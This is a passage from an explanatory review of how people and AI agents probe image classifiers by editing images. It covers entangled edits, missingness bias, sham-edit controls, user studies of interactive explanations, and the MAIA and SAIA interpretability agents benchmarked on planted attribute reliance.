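Results can depend on the editor even when the edits look reasonable. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), which again studied models that process both images and text, measured how often changing a feature that a model gave as the reason for its decision also changed that decision. For one model, the decision changed 82.1 per cent of the time with one editor and 74.9 per cent with another, though the ranking of the three methods compared stayed the same. Repeating a surprising probe with a second editor is an easy way to check that the result isn't peculiar to the first.

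Programs can now run the whole probing loop. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) makes plausible edits to an image, keeps the version the model handles worst, and edits that version again. Several leading models performed much worse on the resulting images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) gives an AI agent the image editor and the classifier's scores so that the agent can form and test its own guesses.

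## When does probing itself name the wrong cause?

A user can draw the wrong conclusion from a probe even when the edited image looks convincing.

### Edits that change several properties at once

In the smile study, the darker version of one face also had slightly larger eyes, so either change could have lowered the score. Such entangled edits are common because image generators learn from photographs in which some properties go together. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows that when an earlier method edited faces from young to old, some of the women got dark patches on their chins, because beards and age were correlated among the men in the data. Entanglement can be especially bad when the classifier relies on a shortcut. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) found that editing straight towards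 the classifier's decision boundary could then change hair colour, gender and makeup at once.

A generator with a separate control for each property would solve this problem. But Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can learn such controls from unlabelled images without further assumptions. Suppose that faces differ only in skin tone $z_1$ and eye size $z_2$, which are independent and follow the same bell curve. Now mix them:

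$$a = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new quantities are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A generator with controls $a$ and $b$ can therefore produce exactly the same faces, equally often, as one with controls $z_1$ and $z_2$, so we cannot tell which pair is right from any number of unlabelled images. Yet the choice matters, because raising $a$ alone changes both skin tone and eye size. The theorem extends this result to any two or more independent factors with a probability density.

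In practice, a method's built-in preferences may happen to suit the data. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images to see how often this works. The random starting numbers and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. They also found no way to identify the good models without labels.

### Matched faces and human ratings

Labels make it possible to separate some properties. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, had people rate 5,000 faces generated by StyleGAN2, then found the direction in the generator's code that best matched each attribute. Moving towards shorter hair also made faces look more masculine, so they removed the overlap between the two directions. If $n_h$ is the direction for hair length and $n_g$ the direction for gender, both of length 1, the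 corrected direction is

$$v = n_h - (n_h \cdot n_g)\,n_g$$

Moving along $v$ leaves the position along $n_g$ unchanged, and the unwanted change in gender was no longer apparent.

They then generated 1,000 sets of eight matched faces, with every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance. People rated each face on seven attributes and on how fake it looked. The study took about 520,000 ratings and cost roughly $6,000, at 1.2 cents per rating. They used the ratings in a regression to estimate how much each attribute affected the errors of two gender classifiers when the other rated attributes were held fixed.

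In an earlier benchmark of politicians' photographs, both classifiers did worst on dark-skinned women. On the matched faces, though, skin colour had a negligible effect, while hair length, facial hair, makeup, age and gender all mattered. Almost none of the light-skinned women in the benchmark had short hair, so an effect of hair length could look like an effect of skin colour.

The ratings also showed that some edits had changed more than intended. Lengthening a man's hair sometimes gave him a beard, which the regression could account for because people had rated facial hair. But the generator tended to add earrings when it turned dark-skinned men into women, and the researchers noticed this only after collecting the ratings. If the classifiers treated earrings as a sign of a woman, they would have made fewer errors on these faces, which could have hidden an effect of skin colour.

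For a follow-up study, *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) collected 555,000 ratings for 48,000 pairs of generated faces. People checked whether edits to age and expression had worked and judged whether the two faces in each pair still looked like the same person.

Edits made by newer image-editing models still need this kind of checking. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, used a diffusion model to change the apparent sex of people in photographs from two collections. Five people inspected each edited pair, and the researchers kept only 230 of 720 pairs from one collection and 144 of 632 from the other. A second group of raters found that blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same in an average of 96 per cent of cases in the first collection and 94 per cent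 in the second.

Even the remaining pairs include some that differ in makeup, because the editor tended to remove it when changing feminine features and raters were instructed not to reject a pair for that alone. An ordinary smile classifier changed its answer on 18 per cent of the 144 pairs. Since makeup affected the classifier in the smile study, makeup rather than the intended edits may have caused some of these changes.

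Automatic checks take less work but mostly test where an edit changed the image. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* reports an average pixel difference of 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it for 480 image pairs. An edit that both darkened the skin and enlarged the eyes would pass this test, because both changes lie inside the face.

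### Edits that produce unfamiliar images

A probe can also fail because the edited image is unlike anything in the training data. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example in which a classifier correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor". Blacking out patches away from the tumour changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. The black patches themselves shifted predictions towards "healthy", an effect known as missingness bias, so a user could wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on the tissue they covered.

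One way to measure the bias is to compare how often the classifier predicts each label before and after random masking. If $p_c$ is the share of clean images with label $c$ and $p'_c$ the share of masked images, then

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c p'_c \ln\frac{p'_c}{p_c}$$

If the classifier labels 50 per cent of clean scans and 80 per cent of masked scans "healthy", the bias is 0.19. Some of that bias may not be error, because random masks sometimes hide the tumour, making "healthy" a reasonable answer. Cases where the tumour stays visible are clearer evidence of error.

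Retraining the network on masked images almost removed the bias on brain scans, reducing it to 0.0007. Filling the patches with the average colour gave inconsistent results across datasets. Sridhar and colleagues propose a linear correction to the network's output scores that makes predictions for masked images agree with those for the originals. It takes less computation than retraining and often worked as well or better. But it also pulls the prediction back towards the original label when the mask covers the real cause, so it could weaken a genuine effect.

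More realistic filling doesn't fully solve the problem, because a network can detect traces of the edit that people miss. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used the program LaMa to fill in parts of medical images (*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*). A radiologist and a gastroenterologist could not reliably tell edited images from unedited ones (AUROC 0.64 and 0.68), but a network trained for the purpose did better on a similar task (0.83).

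### Sham edits

A sham edit applies the same tool to an area of the same size and shape that doesn't contain the suspected cause. Subtracting the sham edit's effect from the target edit's effect removes much of the effect of editing itself.

Gurram and colleagues tested models that answer questions about images, such as whether a colonoscopy picture shows a polyp. They took 219 images with a lesion and made two versions of each, one with the lesion erased and one with a sham edit elsewhere. Their measure is

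$$\text{gap} = P(\text{lesion denied} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{lesion denied} \mid \text{sham edit})$$

where "denied" means that the model answered "absent" or referred the case to someone else. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, as does one that answers "absent" whenever an image looks edited. Nine commercial models scored between 0.27 and 0.47. MedScope-4B, a small model that the researchers trained on images edited in this way, scored 0.76. It denied 90 per cent of the erased lesions and 15 per cent of the lesions left intact by the sham edit.

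A preliminary model trained on erased lesions but not on sham edits classified 43 per cent of 125 intact lesions as absent after a sham edit with an unfamiliar tool. Adding sham edits to the training reduced this to 16 per cent. Testing the preliminary model only on erased lesions would have made much of its response to editing look like a response to missing lesions.

Sham edits have limits too. They usually lie in a different part of the image, and an edit near the lesion may have a larger effect than one far away. They also don't show whether the target edit removed the lesion. The two specialists still saw a lesion in 16 of the 36 images from which LaMa was meant to erase it, though they also saw one in 5 of 36 images that had never contained one. The commercial models still reported the lesion 43 per cent of the time on the 20 erasures that the specialists accepted, so leftover traces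 don't explain all of their wrong answers.

For everyday objects, the act of editing an image can have only a small effect. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment* by Mohammad and Younis (2026), erasing an object shifted two models' log-odds of reporting it by 2.8 to 3.8, while sham edits to the background shifted them by only 0.3 to 0.4. But an object detector still found the erased object in 20 of 100 images.

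### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a user suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital tag. The user erases the tag from six radiographs and, in separate copies, erases a patch of the same size from another corner. The table shows the change in the raw score for "disease".

| Radiograph | Tag erased | Sham edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
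| 2 | −1.4 | −1.5 | +0.1 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| 4 | −2.2 | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| 5 | −1.6 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| 6 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Average | −1.37 | −1.00 | −0.37 |

For a radiograph with a raw score of 1, erasing the tag would lower the probability of disease from 73 to 41 per cent on average, but the sham edit alone would lower it to 50 per cent. Only the difference between the two edits, −0.37 in raw score, is evidence about the tag. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.94 to 0.21, so the results from the six radiographs are compatible with the tag having no effect. If 60 radiographs gave the same average and spread, the interval would run from −0.51 to −0.23, and the user could be fairly confident that the tag has a modest effect.

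### Trying a second editor

A second image editor sometimes gives almost the same result as the first. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) edited the features that a model had cited as reasons for its answers, then scored whether its new answers and explanations fitted the edited images. The average score was 0.61 with one editor and 0.60 with another. Using a different language model to choose the features and grade the answers changed the scores more, lowering them to 0.53 and 0.54.

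Gurram and colleagues report less reassuring results. On 125 cases, one commercial model's gap was 0.56 with one editing tool and 0.39 with another, so a user could reach quite different conclusions about how much the model relied on the lesion. Even agreement between tools wouldn't prove the cause, because two tools trained on similar photographs may both remove makeup when they make a face look more masculine.

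### Causes that combine or stand in for each other

Even perfect edits can mislead a user who changes one property at a time. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.9 for "disease" if a radiograph has a hospital tag, a bright border or both, and 0.1 otherwise. With $t$ and $s$ equal to 1 when the tag and the border are present and 0 when they are absent, its output is

$$f(t,s) = 0.1 + 0.8\,(t + s - ts)$$

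When a radiograph has both cues, erasing only the tag or only the border leaves the output at 0.9. A user who tried only these two edits would wrongly conclude that neither cue affects the output. Erasing both lowers the output to 0.1, because the two cues together determine it.

Adding either cue to a clean image would also reveal the problem, since it raises the output from 0.1 to 0.9. But adding one cue at a time has no effect on a classifier that needs both, such as $f(t,s) = 0.1 + 0.8\,ts$. For that classifier, erasing either cue from an image that has both lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.1. So it makes sense to test both adding and erasing cues. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten suspected cues can form 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations in all.

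Ding and colleagues allow for such backups in their scoring. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, removing the headlights may not change its answer, so they don't count an unchanged answer as a failure.

Researchers have also measured interactions. Mohammad and Younis compared the combined effect of several misleading cues, such as false text in the image and a false hint in the question, with the sum of their separate effects. Across 25 pairings of model and test set, the two differed by 0.14 in accuracy on average. When the difference was large, the combined effect was usually smaller than the sum, as expected when accuracy has little further to fall. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the gap in errors between male and female faces was fairly constant among younger and middle-aged adults but different for children, teenagers and older people, so probing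 only the first two groups would have missed the interaction.

### Testing only what one suspects

Confirmation bias can mislead people who probe a classifier too. Someone who suspects that makeup affects the prediction may add it, see the score change and stop testing, without learning that hair length matters more. Balakrishnan and colleagues similarly overlooked earrings because they hadn't thought to ask raters about them.

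A user who keeps trying edits until one changes the score can also mistake an irrelevant feature for a cause. Suppose each irrelevant edit has a 10 per cent chance of changing the score enough to look important, because of side effects or editing traces. A user who tries ten independent irrelevant edits then has a $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 per cent, chance of finding at least one false cause.

Choosing the images, the edits and the measure in advance protects against picking only examples that fit the hypothesis. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested how models answer when a picture conflicts with the answer they would normally give. The researchers predicted beforehand that sharpening an object or raising its contrast would make the models answer according to the picture more often. The prediction failed for all nine models. If the researchers had chosen examples afterwards, they could probably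 have found a few pictures that supported it.

Gurram and colleagues also tested their own model, MedScope-4B, on 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, each with one frame that showed a polyp and one that didn't. They had set this test in advance, and the model failed it. The equivalent of the gap was 0.24 for MedScope-4B, the same as for the model it was built from, and 0.47 for the best commercial model tested. MedScope-4B's large advantage on edited images had disappeared. Frames from the same video differ in more than the polyp, so they can't isolate a cause as well as an edit can. But they contain no editing traces, so they are useful for checking whether a result from edited images also holds for real ones.

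## Do people judge a model better when they can probe it?

So far, probing has mostly been done by researchers demonstrating their own tools. Other users may not know what to edit or how to read the result. Studies with such users have found that interactive explanations can help them learn how a simple model behaves, but have not found that they get better at telling whether its predictions are right.

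### Learning how a model behaves

The clearest benefit of probing comes from a study that did not use images. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues asked 199 online workers to work out how an algorithm sorted applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The algorithm was a linear model with a fixed weight for each applicant attribute, such as a test score.

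Each participant used one of five randomly assigned interfaces. Two were interactive, letting users change any attribute and see how the decision changed, while two were static and only let users browse a fixed set of applicants. One interface of each kind also had a bar chart showing how much each attribute contributed to the decision. The fifth interface showed only a list of the attributes. Everyone then answered 12 questions about the algorithm, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. The averages below are calculated from the paper's regression results.

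| Interface | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Static, no chart | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Static, with chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, no chart | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, with chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues estimated the benefit of interaction at about two questions. Their figures imply that this comparison counted people who saw only the list as static users. Without that group, the benefit was 1.8 questions without a chart and 1.5 with one, both still well beyond chance.

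The bar chart is a feature attribution, and an exact one for a linear model, so the table lets us roughly compare attribution with probing. People who had the chart but couldn't change the applicants' attributes got 6.0 questions right, compared with 6.9 for people who could change the attributes but had no chart. That difference is about twice its standard error, but the second group also spent two and a half minutes longer. Both groups had an easier task than users of an image classifier, because changing one attribute didn't change the others and each attribute had the same weight for every applicant.

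Three of the 12 questions come close to testing whether people had found a cause. In these, the researchers hid an attribute's name and asked how raising its value would affect the decision, so nobody could answer from general knowledge about admissions. But the paper reports only the total score for all 12 questions.

People who used the interactive interface also rated their own understanding about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. But they didn't trust the algorithm more, and some participants objected to any algorithm deciding who gets into university, however well they understood it.

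### Telling whether a prediction is right

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, gave people similar controls but asked them to predict real outcomes. The three tasks were to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and what profession a person had, based on a short biography. Static users saw the model's prediction and the important features highlighted. Interactive users could also change the defendant's profile, or delete words from the biography, and see whether the prediction changed.

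Each task had 1,296 participants, divided equally among six combinations of help during training and help during the test. Interactive explanations did not make people more accurate than static ones in any of the three tasks. They also did not make people less likely to agree with the model when it was wrong. Yet in both tasks about defendants, people with interactive explanations were more likely to say the help was useful.

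These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because the two studies tested different things. The model that predicted reoffending was right about 66 per cent of the time on defendants like those in its training data. A participant who had learned exactly how age and past crimes affected its output still wouldn't know which third of its predictions were wrong. Identifying those errors takes information about defendants that isn't in the model, and altering a profile doesn't provide any.

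Liu and colleagues also worry that interaction reinforces people's biases. When they asked participants which features had most influenced their own predictions of reoffending, interactive users named race and sex more often than static users did. But race was among the three features most strongly correlated with reoffending in the dataset, so some participants may have named it because they had seen the model's prediction change with it. The question was about participants' own reasoning, so their answers don't show whether they understood the model's.

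### Choosing which parts of a bird to compare

In the most direct test with an image classifier, people also judged whether its predictions were right. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, used a bird classifier called CHM-Corr. To label a new photograph, CHM-Corr finds the 50 most similar training photographs. It divides the new photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, compares them with the corresponding patches in each of the 50, and bases the label on the best matches.

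The researchers added an interface, CHM-Corr++, that lets users probe the classifier, much as occlusion does, by clicking on the patches it should compare. The classifier then returns a new label and new matches. In one example, the classifier used only patches from a cardinal's body and labelled the bird a summer tanager, which is also red. When the user selected patches covering both the body and the beak, the label changed to "cardinal".

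Eighteen people took part, most of them graduate students in machine learning. They accepted or rejected the classifier's original label for each photograph. Half the labels were right, so guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. They made 1,400 decisions in 70 sets of 20. In the static condition, people saw five training photographs of the predicted species, with the best-matching patches linked to those in the new photograph. In the interactive condition, people saw the same kind of explanation and could also choose patches, which they did about twice per photograph. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

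| Original label | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 85.21 | 86.79 |
| Wrong | 60.13 | 59.39 |
| All | 72.68 | 73.57 |

The overall difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.749), but the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. If we treat the 70 sets as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 6. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the same people completed several sets. The static condition used matched photographs rather than a heat map, so the result provides little evidence about how probing compares with a saliency map.

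Nguyen and colleagues then divided the interactive decisions according to what happened to the label after the user chose new patches.

| Original label | Label after choosing patches | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Unchanged | 90.80 |
| Right | Changed to a wrong one | 75.21 |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 52.55 |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong one | 62.11 |
| Wrong | Changed to the right one | 65.43 |

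People seem to have trusted a label more if it stayed the same when they probed the classifier. This helped when the label was right, but they also accepted 47 per cent of the wrong labels that stayed the same. A changed label could also mislead people into rejecting a correct answer. In one case, the classifier correctly identified a rufous hummingbird, but a user's choice of patches changed the label to "Anna's hummingbird".

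Still, a change of label was some evidence that the original label was wrong. If every interactive decision falls into one of the five rows, the percentages imply that the label changed for roughly a quarter of the right labels and for between half and 70 per cent of the wrong ones. Someone who rejected every label that changed and accepted the rest would have made about 64 to 73 per cent of decisions correctly. The participants did about as well as the upper end of this range, so they may not have had much more to gain from this probe.

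Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of improvement. One is that the birds were large, centred and easy to see, so the classifier was usually comparing sensible patches already. Photographs of cluttered scenes might give users more to correct. The other is that no choice of patches can fix some mistakes. If none of the 50 retrieved photographs shows the right species, the classifier can't reach the right label. In one example, the classifier gave a chipping sparrow four different wrong labels as the user tried new patches.

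The second explanation probably accounts for only a small part of the result. Participants only had to reject a wrong label, which they could do without finding the right one. They rejected the wrong label just 3 points more often when it changed to the right one than when it changed to another wrong one.

### Accepting a label and naming its cause

Even a large improvement on this task wouldn't show that people had found the cause of the predictions. Suppose a classifier labels any bird on a cactus a "Gila woodpecker", after a species that lives in the desert. If every test photograph shows a woodpecker on a cactus, and half the birds are Gila woodpeckers, an ornithologist could judge every label correctly by looking at the birds, without learning that the classifier relies on the cactus. A user who had discovered the rule but couldn't tell woodpeckers apart could only guess which labels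 were right, and would score about 50 per cent.

The difference matters when someone has to repair the classifier or decide where to use it. The second user knows that the classifier will probably fail on photographs of Gila woodpeckers without cacti, while the ornithologist would notice those failures only after they happened.

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, asked people to find the causes of a classifier's predictions. The researchers trained the classifier on ten species of bird and chose the training photographs so that it would learn false or incomplete cues. All the Gila woodpeckers appeared with a cactus, and none of the other birds did, so the cactus was one of the causes to find. The photographs of pine grosbeaks showed mostly red males, so the classifier had trouble with the yellow females.

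Eighteen machine-learning practitioners then had an hour to decide whether the classifier was ready for use and what to fix. They had SmoothGrad maps, tables of the features other people had identified in such maps, a table showing which species the classifier confused, and a search tool for "what-if" questions. They scored 3.5 on average, with one point for each fault they found and suitably corrected, and half a point for a fault without a correction.

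Participants concentrated on the classifier's visible mistakes. Most needed a hint from the researchers to consider that it could also be right for the wrong reason. The researchers discussed four particular failures with each participant, so the average of 3.5 doesn't show what people would have found on their own.

The search tool found existing photographs without a cactus instead of removing the cactus from one, so it was not a probe in the sense used here. Only half the participants used it. Since everyone had access to all the features, we can't tell whether the maps, the tables or the searches led people to the faults.

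None of the studies covered here gave one group a saliency map and another a probe, then asked both to name a planted cause. Of the two closest experiments, described earlier, the one with captioned photographs used only saliency maps, and the one with hidden triggers used only images from feature-synthesis tools.

A proper trial would also need networks without a planted cause. Otherwise, someone who suspected a shortcut in every network would seem good at finding them. Both groups should have the same amount of time, since interactive users took longer in the studies by Cheng and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. If 30 per cent of people can name the cause from a map and 50 per cent can with a probe, the trial would need about 93 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

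### Designing a probe that people can use

Panigrahi and colleagues studied what people like and dislike about interactive explanations. Their 24 participants varied in their experience of machine learning and birdwatching. Each tried 12 mock-up explanations of a bird classifier's predictions, which combined three kinds of explanation (a heat map, a bar chart of concepts such as "wings", and a set of matching parts from other photographs) with four ways of presenting them. One presentation was static, and the other three added the slider, the cursor labels or the menus for editing the bird.

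Participants preferred the labels, called overlays, to both the static version and the editing menus. Overlays also made it easiest to connect the explanation to parts of the photograph. Participants rated the editing menus worst for showing too much information, and 12 people found them overwhelming. The six menus had two options each, which made 64 versions of the bird possible. An edit could change the picture, the prediction and the explanation at once, and 11 people struggled to tell which edit had caused which change.

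However, editing helped six people work out how to read the concept chart, in which a line through a concept meant that it was absent from the photograph. They changed the bird and watched how the chart changed. The static chart confused sixteen people. Twenty people said that editing was useful for understanding the classifier's reasoning in general.

Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model, however, did not differ significantly across the four presentations. Participants had only about two minutes with each explanation, which was a particular disadvantage for editing. Panigrahi and colleagues report preferences and comments but no accuracy on a task, so we can't tell whether anyone understood the model correctly. Because the study used mock-ups, it also did not test whether people could find what a working classifier relies on.

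Without being told to, people in 61 of the 72 sessions with the editing menus tended to change one part of the bird at a time and restore it before trying the next. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend that the interface allow only one edit at a time. They also recommend limiting the number of possible edits and starting with a static view that makes sense by itself.

The one-edit rule makes each result easier to interpret, but it would miss causes that can substitute for each other, like the hospital tag and the bright border in the earlier example. A better design might start with single edits and then offer pairs. Six menus would give six single edits and 15 pairs, far fewer than the 64 possible versions.

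Users also need some idea of what to try. In a pilot study by Liu and colleagues, some of the 15 participants hardly touched the controls, while others played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Before the main experiment, the researchers added an animated example and a reminder to use the controls. Interactive explanations still didn't improve accuracy, so instructions alone may not be enough. But when participants in the study by Balayn and colleagues got stuck, they started finding faults once they heard how others had used the tools. The difference may again lie in the task, because looking for a model's faults gives people a reason to experiment with it.

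Panigrahi and colleagues also warn that confirmation bias might lead people to keep editing until the explanation matches what they already thought. An interface could make this harder by asking users to predict the result before each edit and by keeping a visible record of the edits that had no effect.

First impressions may also bias users, because someone who sees a model do well at the start may be slower to notice its faults later. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 713 people in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*. Participants saw blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly marked the region a classifier had used. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. There was no real classifier, so the researchers could decide when mistakes appeared.

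In the first experiment, the box was right 60 per cent of the time overall, but some people saw most of the errors early and others saw most of them late. The order made little difference to how accurately people placed the box or how much they said they trusted the classifier. For difficult photographs with a misplaced box, people who saw most of the errors early agreed with the box slightly less than those who saw them late (average overlap of 19 per cent compared with 24 per cent). In the second experiment, participants believed that the classifier had been updated between two sessions. Its accuracy before the update did not affect how much they agreed with it afterwards.

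This is encouraging for tools that let people correct explanations, but participants could check every box against the face in the photograph. Someone probing for an unknown cause can't check their answer that way, so first impressions could matter more.

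## Can an AI agent do the probing?

Some participants in the user studies hardly touched the controls because they didn't know what to try. A language model can suggest edits and easily run dozens of them. Several groups have therefore built agents in which a language model chooses an experiment, writes the code for it, reads the result and chooses the next one.

### From MAIA to SAIA

Early agents of this kind could not see images. According to MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, they failed to accurately describe almost half of the functions in a benchmark. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) then introduced MAIA, which ran on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that processes both images and text. MAIA wrote short programs that could find the 15 real photographs to which a neuron responds most strongly, generate new images,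 and edit existing ones. To guard against confirmation bias, it could also have a second copy of GPT-4V describe the results without being given MAIA's current guess.

The researchers tested MAIA on 85 artificial neurons whose behaviour they had defined. People compared its descriptions with those of MILAN, an older method that describes the photographs that activate a neuron most but runs no experiments. They judged MAIA's descriptions closer to the truth 73 per cent of the time. MAIA's descriptions also beat those of human experts, who used the same tools on a subset of the neurons, 53 per cent of the time.

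In another test, a network had learned four dog breeds from images in which each breed appeared with a certain type of background, so it could use the background as a shortcut. MAIA examined 50 neurons in the last layer and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of background. A simple classifier trained on those 22 neurons was right on 83.7 per cent of images with new pairings of breed and background, compared with 73.1 per cent for the original network and 75.7 per cent for 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method. But Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed supervision. It drew conclusions from too few images and showed confirmation bias, and its image editor sometimes removed the wrong object.

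SAIA, short for "self-reflective automated interpretability agent", adds a test of the agent's own conclusion. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues described it in October 2025 in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, and works as follows:

1. The agent retrieves the real images that the classifier scores highest for a target such as "suit".
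2. It lists attributes that might explain the scores, then generates or edits images to test them.
3. It revises the list after each experiment until it can state a conclusion.
4. A separate language model writes descriptions of ten images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. All 20 include the target, and an image generator produces them.
5. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, the agent studies the results and returns to step 2. It stops after ten rounds at most, though most runs took two to four.

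In one run, the agent first concluded that a suit classifier gave higher scores to suits in corporate settings, but in the check some suits in offices scored low and some elsewhere scored high. The agent then compared men with women and concluded that the classifier gave higher scores to suits worn by men. In the examples shown from the next check, the images expected to score high got 0.65 to 0.75 and the others 0.17 to 0.27.

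### A benchmark of 130 models

To know the right answers, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with 18 types of dependency. They didn't train these classifiers on altered data, as researchers had in most of the planted-cause tests of saliency maps. Instead, they joined two existing models. An object detector gives a score $O(x)$ for the target, such as a bird, and an attribute model decides whether a condition, such as a beach background, is met. The poster for *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* gives the combined output:

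$$
f(x) = \begin{cases}
\text{a random number from 0 to 0.1} & \text{if there is no bird}\\
O(x) & \text{if there is a bird on a beach}\\
(1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if there is a bird elsewhere}
\end{cases}
$$

So $\alpha$ is the share of the score that the classifier removes when the attribute is missing. The paper is confusing on this point. It describes the score as "discounted by a multiplication factor of α", which suggests $\alpha\,O(x)$, but also states that a higher $\alpha$ means stronger reliance. One line in the appendix equates $\alpha = 1$ with no discount, but the lines after it describe accuracy falling as $\alpha$ rises. The poster's formula fits everything except that line, which probably should have read $\alpha = 0$.

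The main experiments used $\alpha = 0.9$ for strong reliance and $\alpha = 0.5$ for weak reliance. A bird that scores 0.8 on a beach would score 0.08 elsewhere under strong reliance and 0.40 under weak reliance. Even the "weak" dependency halves the score, so it may be much easier to find than a natural shortcut that changes a prediction only slightly.

The benchmark also suits an agent that works with words, because a short phrase can describe each planted dependency. The dependencies are colours, materials, settings, states such as "flying", and the age or gender of a person in the picture. A slight difference in contrast between two scanners would be harder to put into words. The agent's instructions listed likely kinds of bias, including settings and demographics, and gave two sample answers, a preference for white dogs and one for surfboards on beaches. White objects and beach settings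 are both among the planted dependencies. The agent was therefore more like the forewarned participants in the dog-breed study than an engineer who has no idea what might be wrong.

### How well the agent did

Li and colleagues graded each description by its predictiveness score. As in the agent's own check, they generated ten images that should score high if the description is right and ten that should score low. They then used a threshold to sort the classifier's actual scores into high and low:

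$$\text{predictiveness} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{predicted}_i = \text{actual}_i\big]$$

If nine of the first ten images score high and eight of the others score low, the result is 17/20, or 0.85.

SAIA's average score rose over the rounds of self-checking and approached that of the true descriptions, for both strong and weak reliance. It also beat all three baselines: a MILAN-style description of the top images, a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model but no self-check, and the best of ten such agents. The last result suggests that the gain didn't come just from making more attempts.

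However, SAIA keeps working until it does well on almost the same test that the researchers used to grade it. In a separate comparison that avoids this problem, GPT-4 was given the true description of each model and chose whether SAIA's description or a baseline's was closer to it. Under strong reliance, it chose SAIA's 59 to 62 per cent of the time, depending on the baseline. This is a modest advantage, since we would expect a rate of 60 per cent if SAIA's description were clearly better for a fifth of the models and equally good for the rest.

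Neither measure shows how often the agent named the right cause. Li and colleagues report this only for ten extra models with two cues each. Five of these models gave a full score only if both cues were present, and the other five gave a full score if either cue was present. The table shows the percentage of models for which each agent found the cues.

| Agent | Full score requires | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
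|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIA | Both cues | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| MAIA-style | Both cues | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| SAIA | Either cue | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| MAIA-style | Either cue | 0 | 40 | 60 |

The researchers suggest that SAIA did poorly on "either" models because it stopped after finding one cue. That can explain only one of its four failures, since it found neither cue in the other three. A likelier reason, which also applied to the hospital tag and the bright border, is that removing one cue changes nothing if the other can stand in for it. For a detector that favoured benches that were wooden or on a beach, the agent's answer was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", probably because such benches are often wooden. With only five models of each kind, though, the difference between four successes and one could easily be due to chance.

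### Teachers and pedestrians

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models. SAIA concluded that CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The researchers then compared the average scores for real photographs with and without each attribute.

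| Target and attribute | Generated, with | Generated, without | Real, with | Real, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, classroom (CLIP) | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Scientist, traditional laboratory (CLIP) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Biker, angled or rear view (YOLOv8) | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Pedestrian, crosswalk (YOLOv8) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

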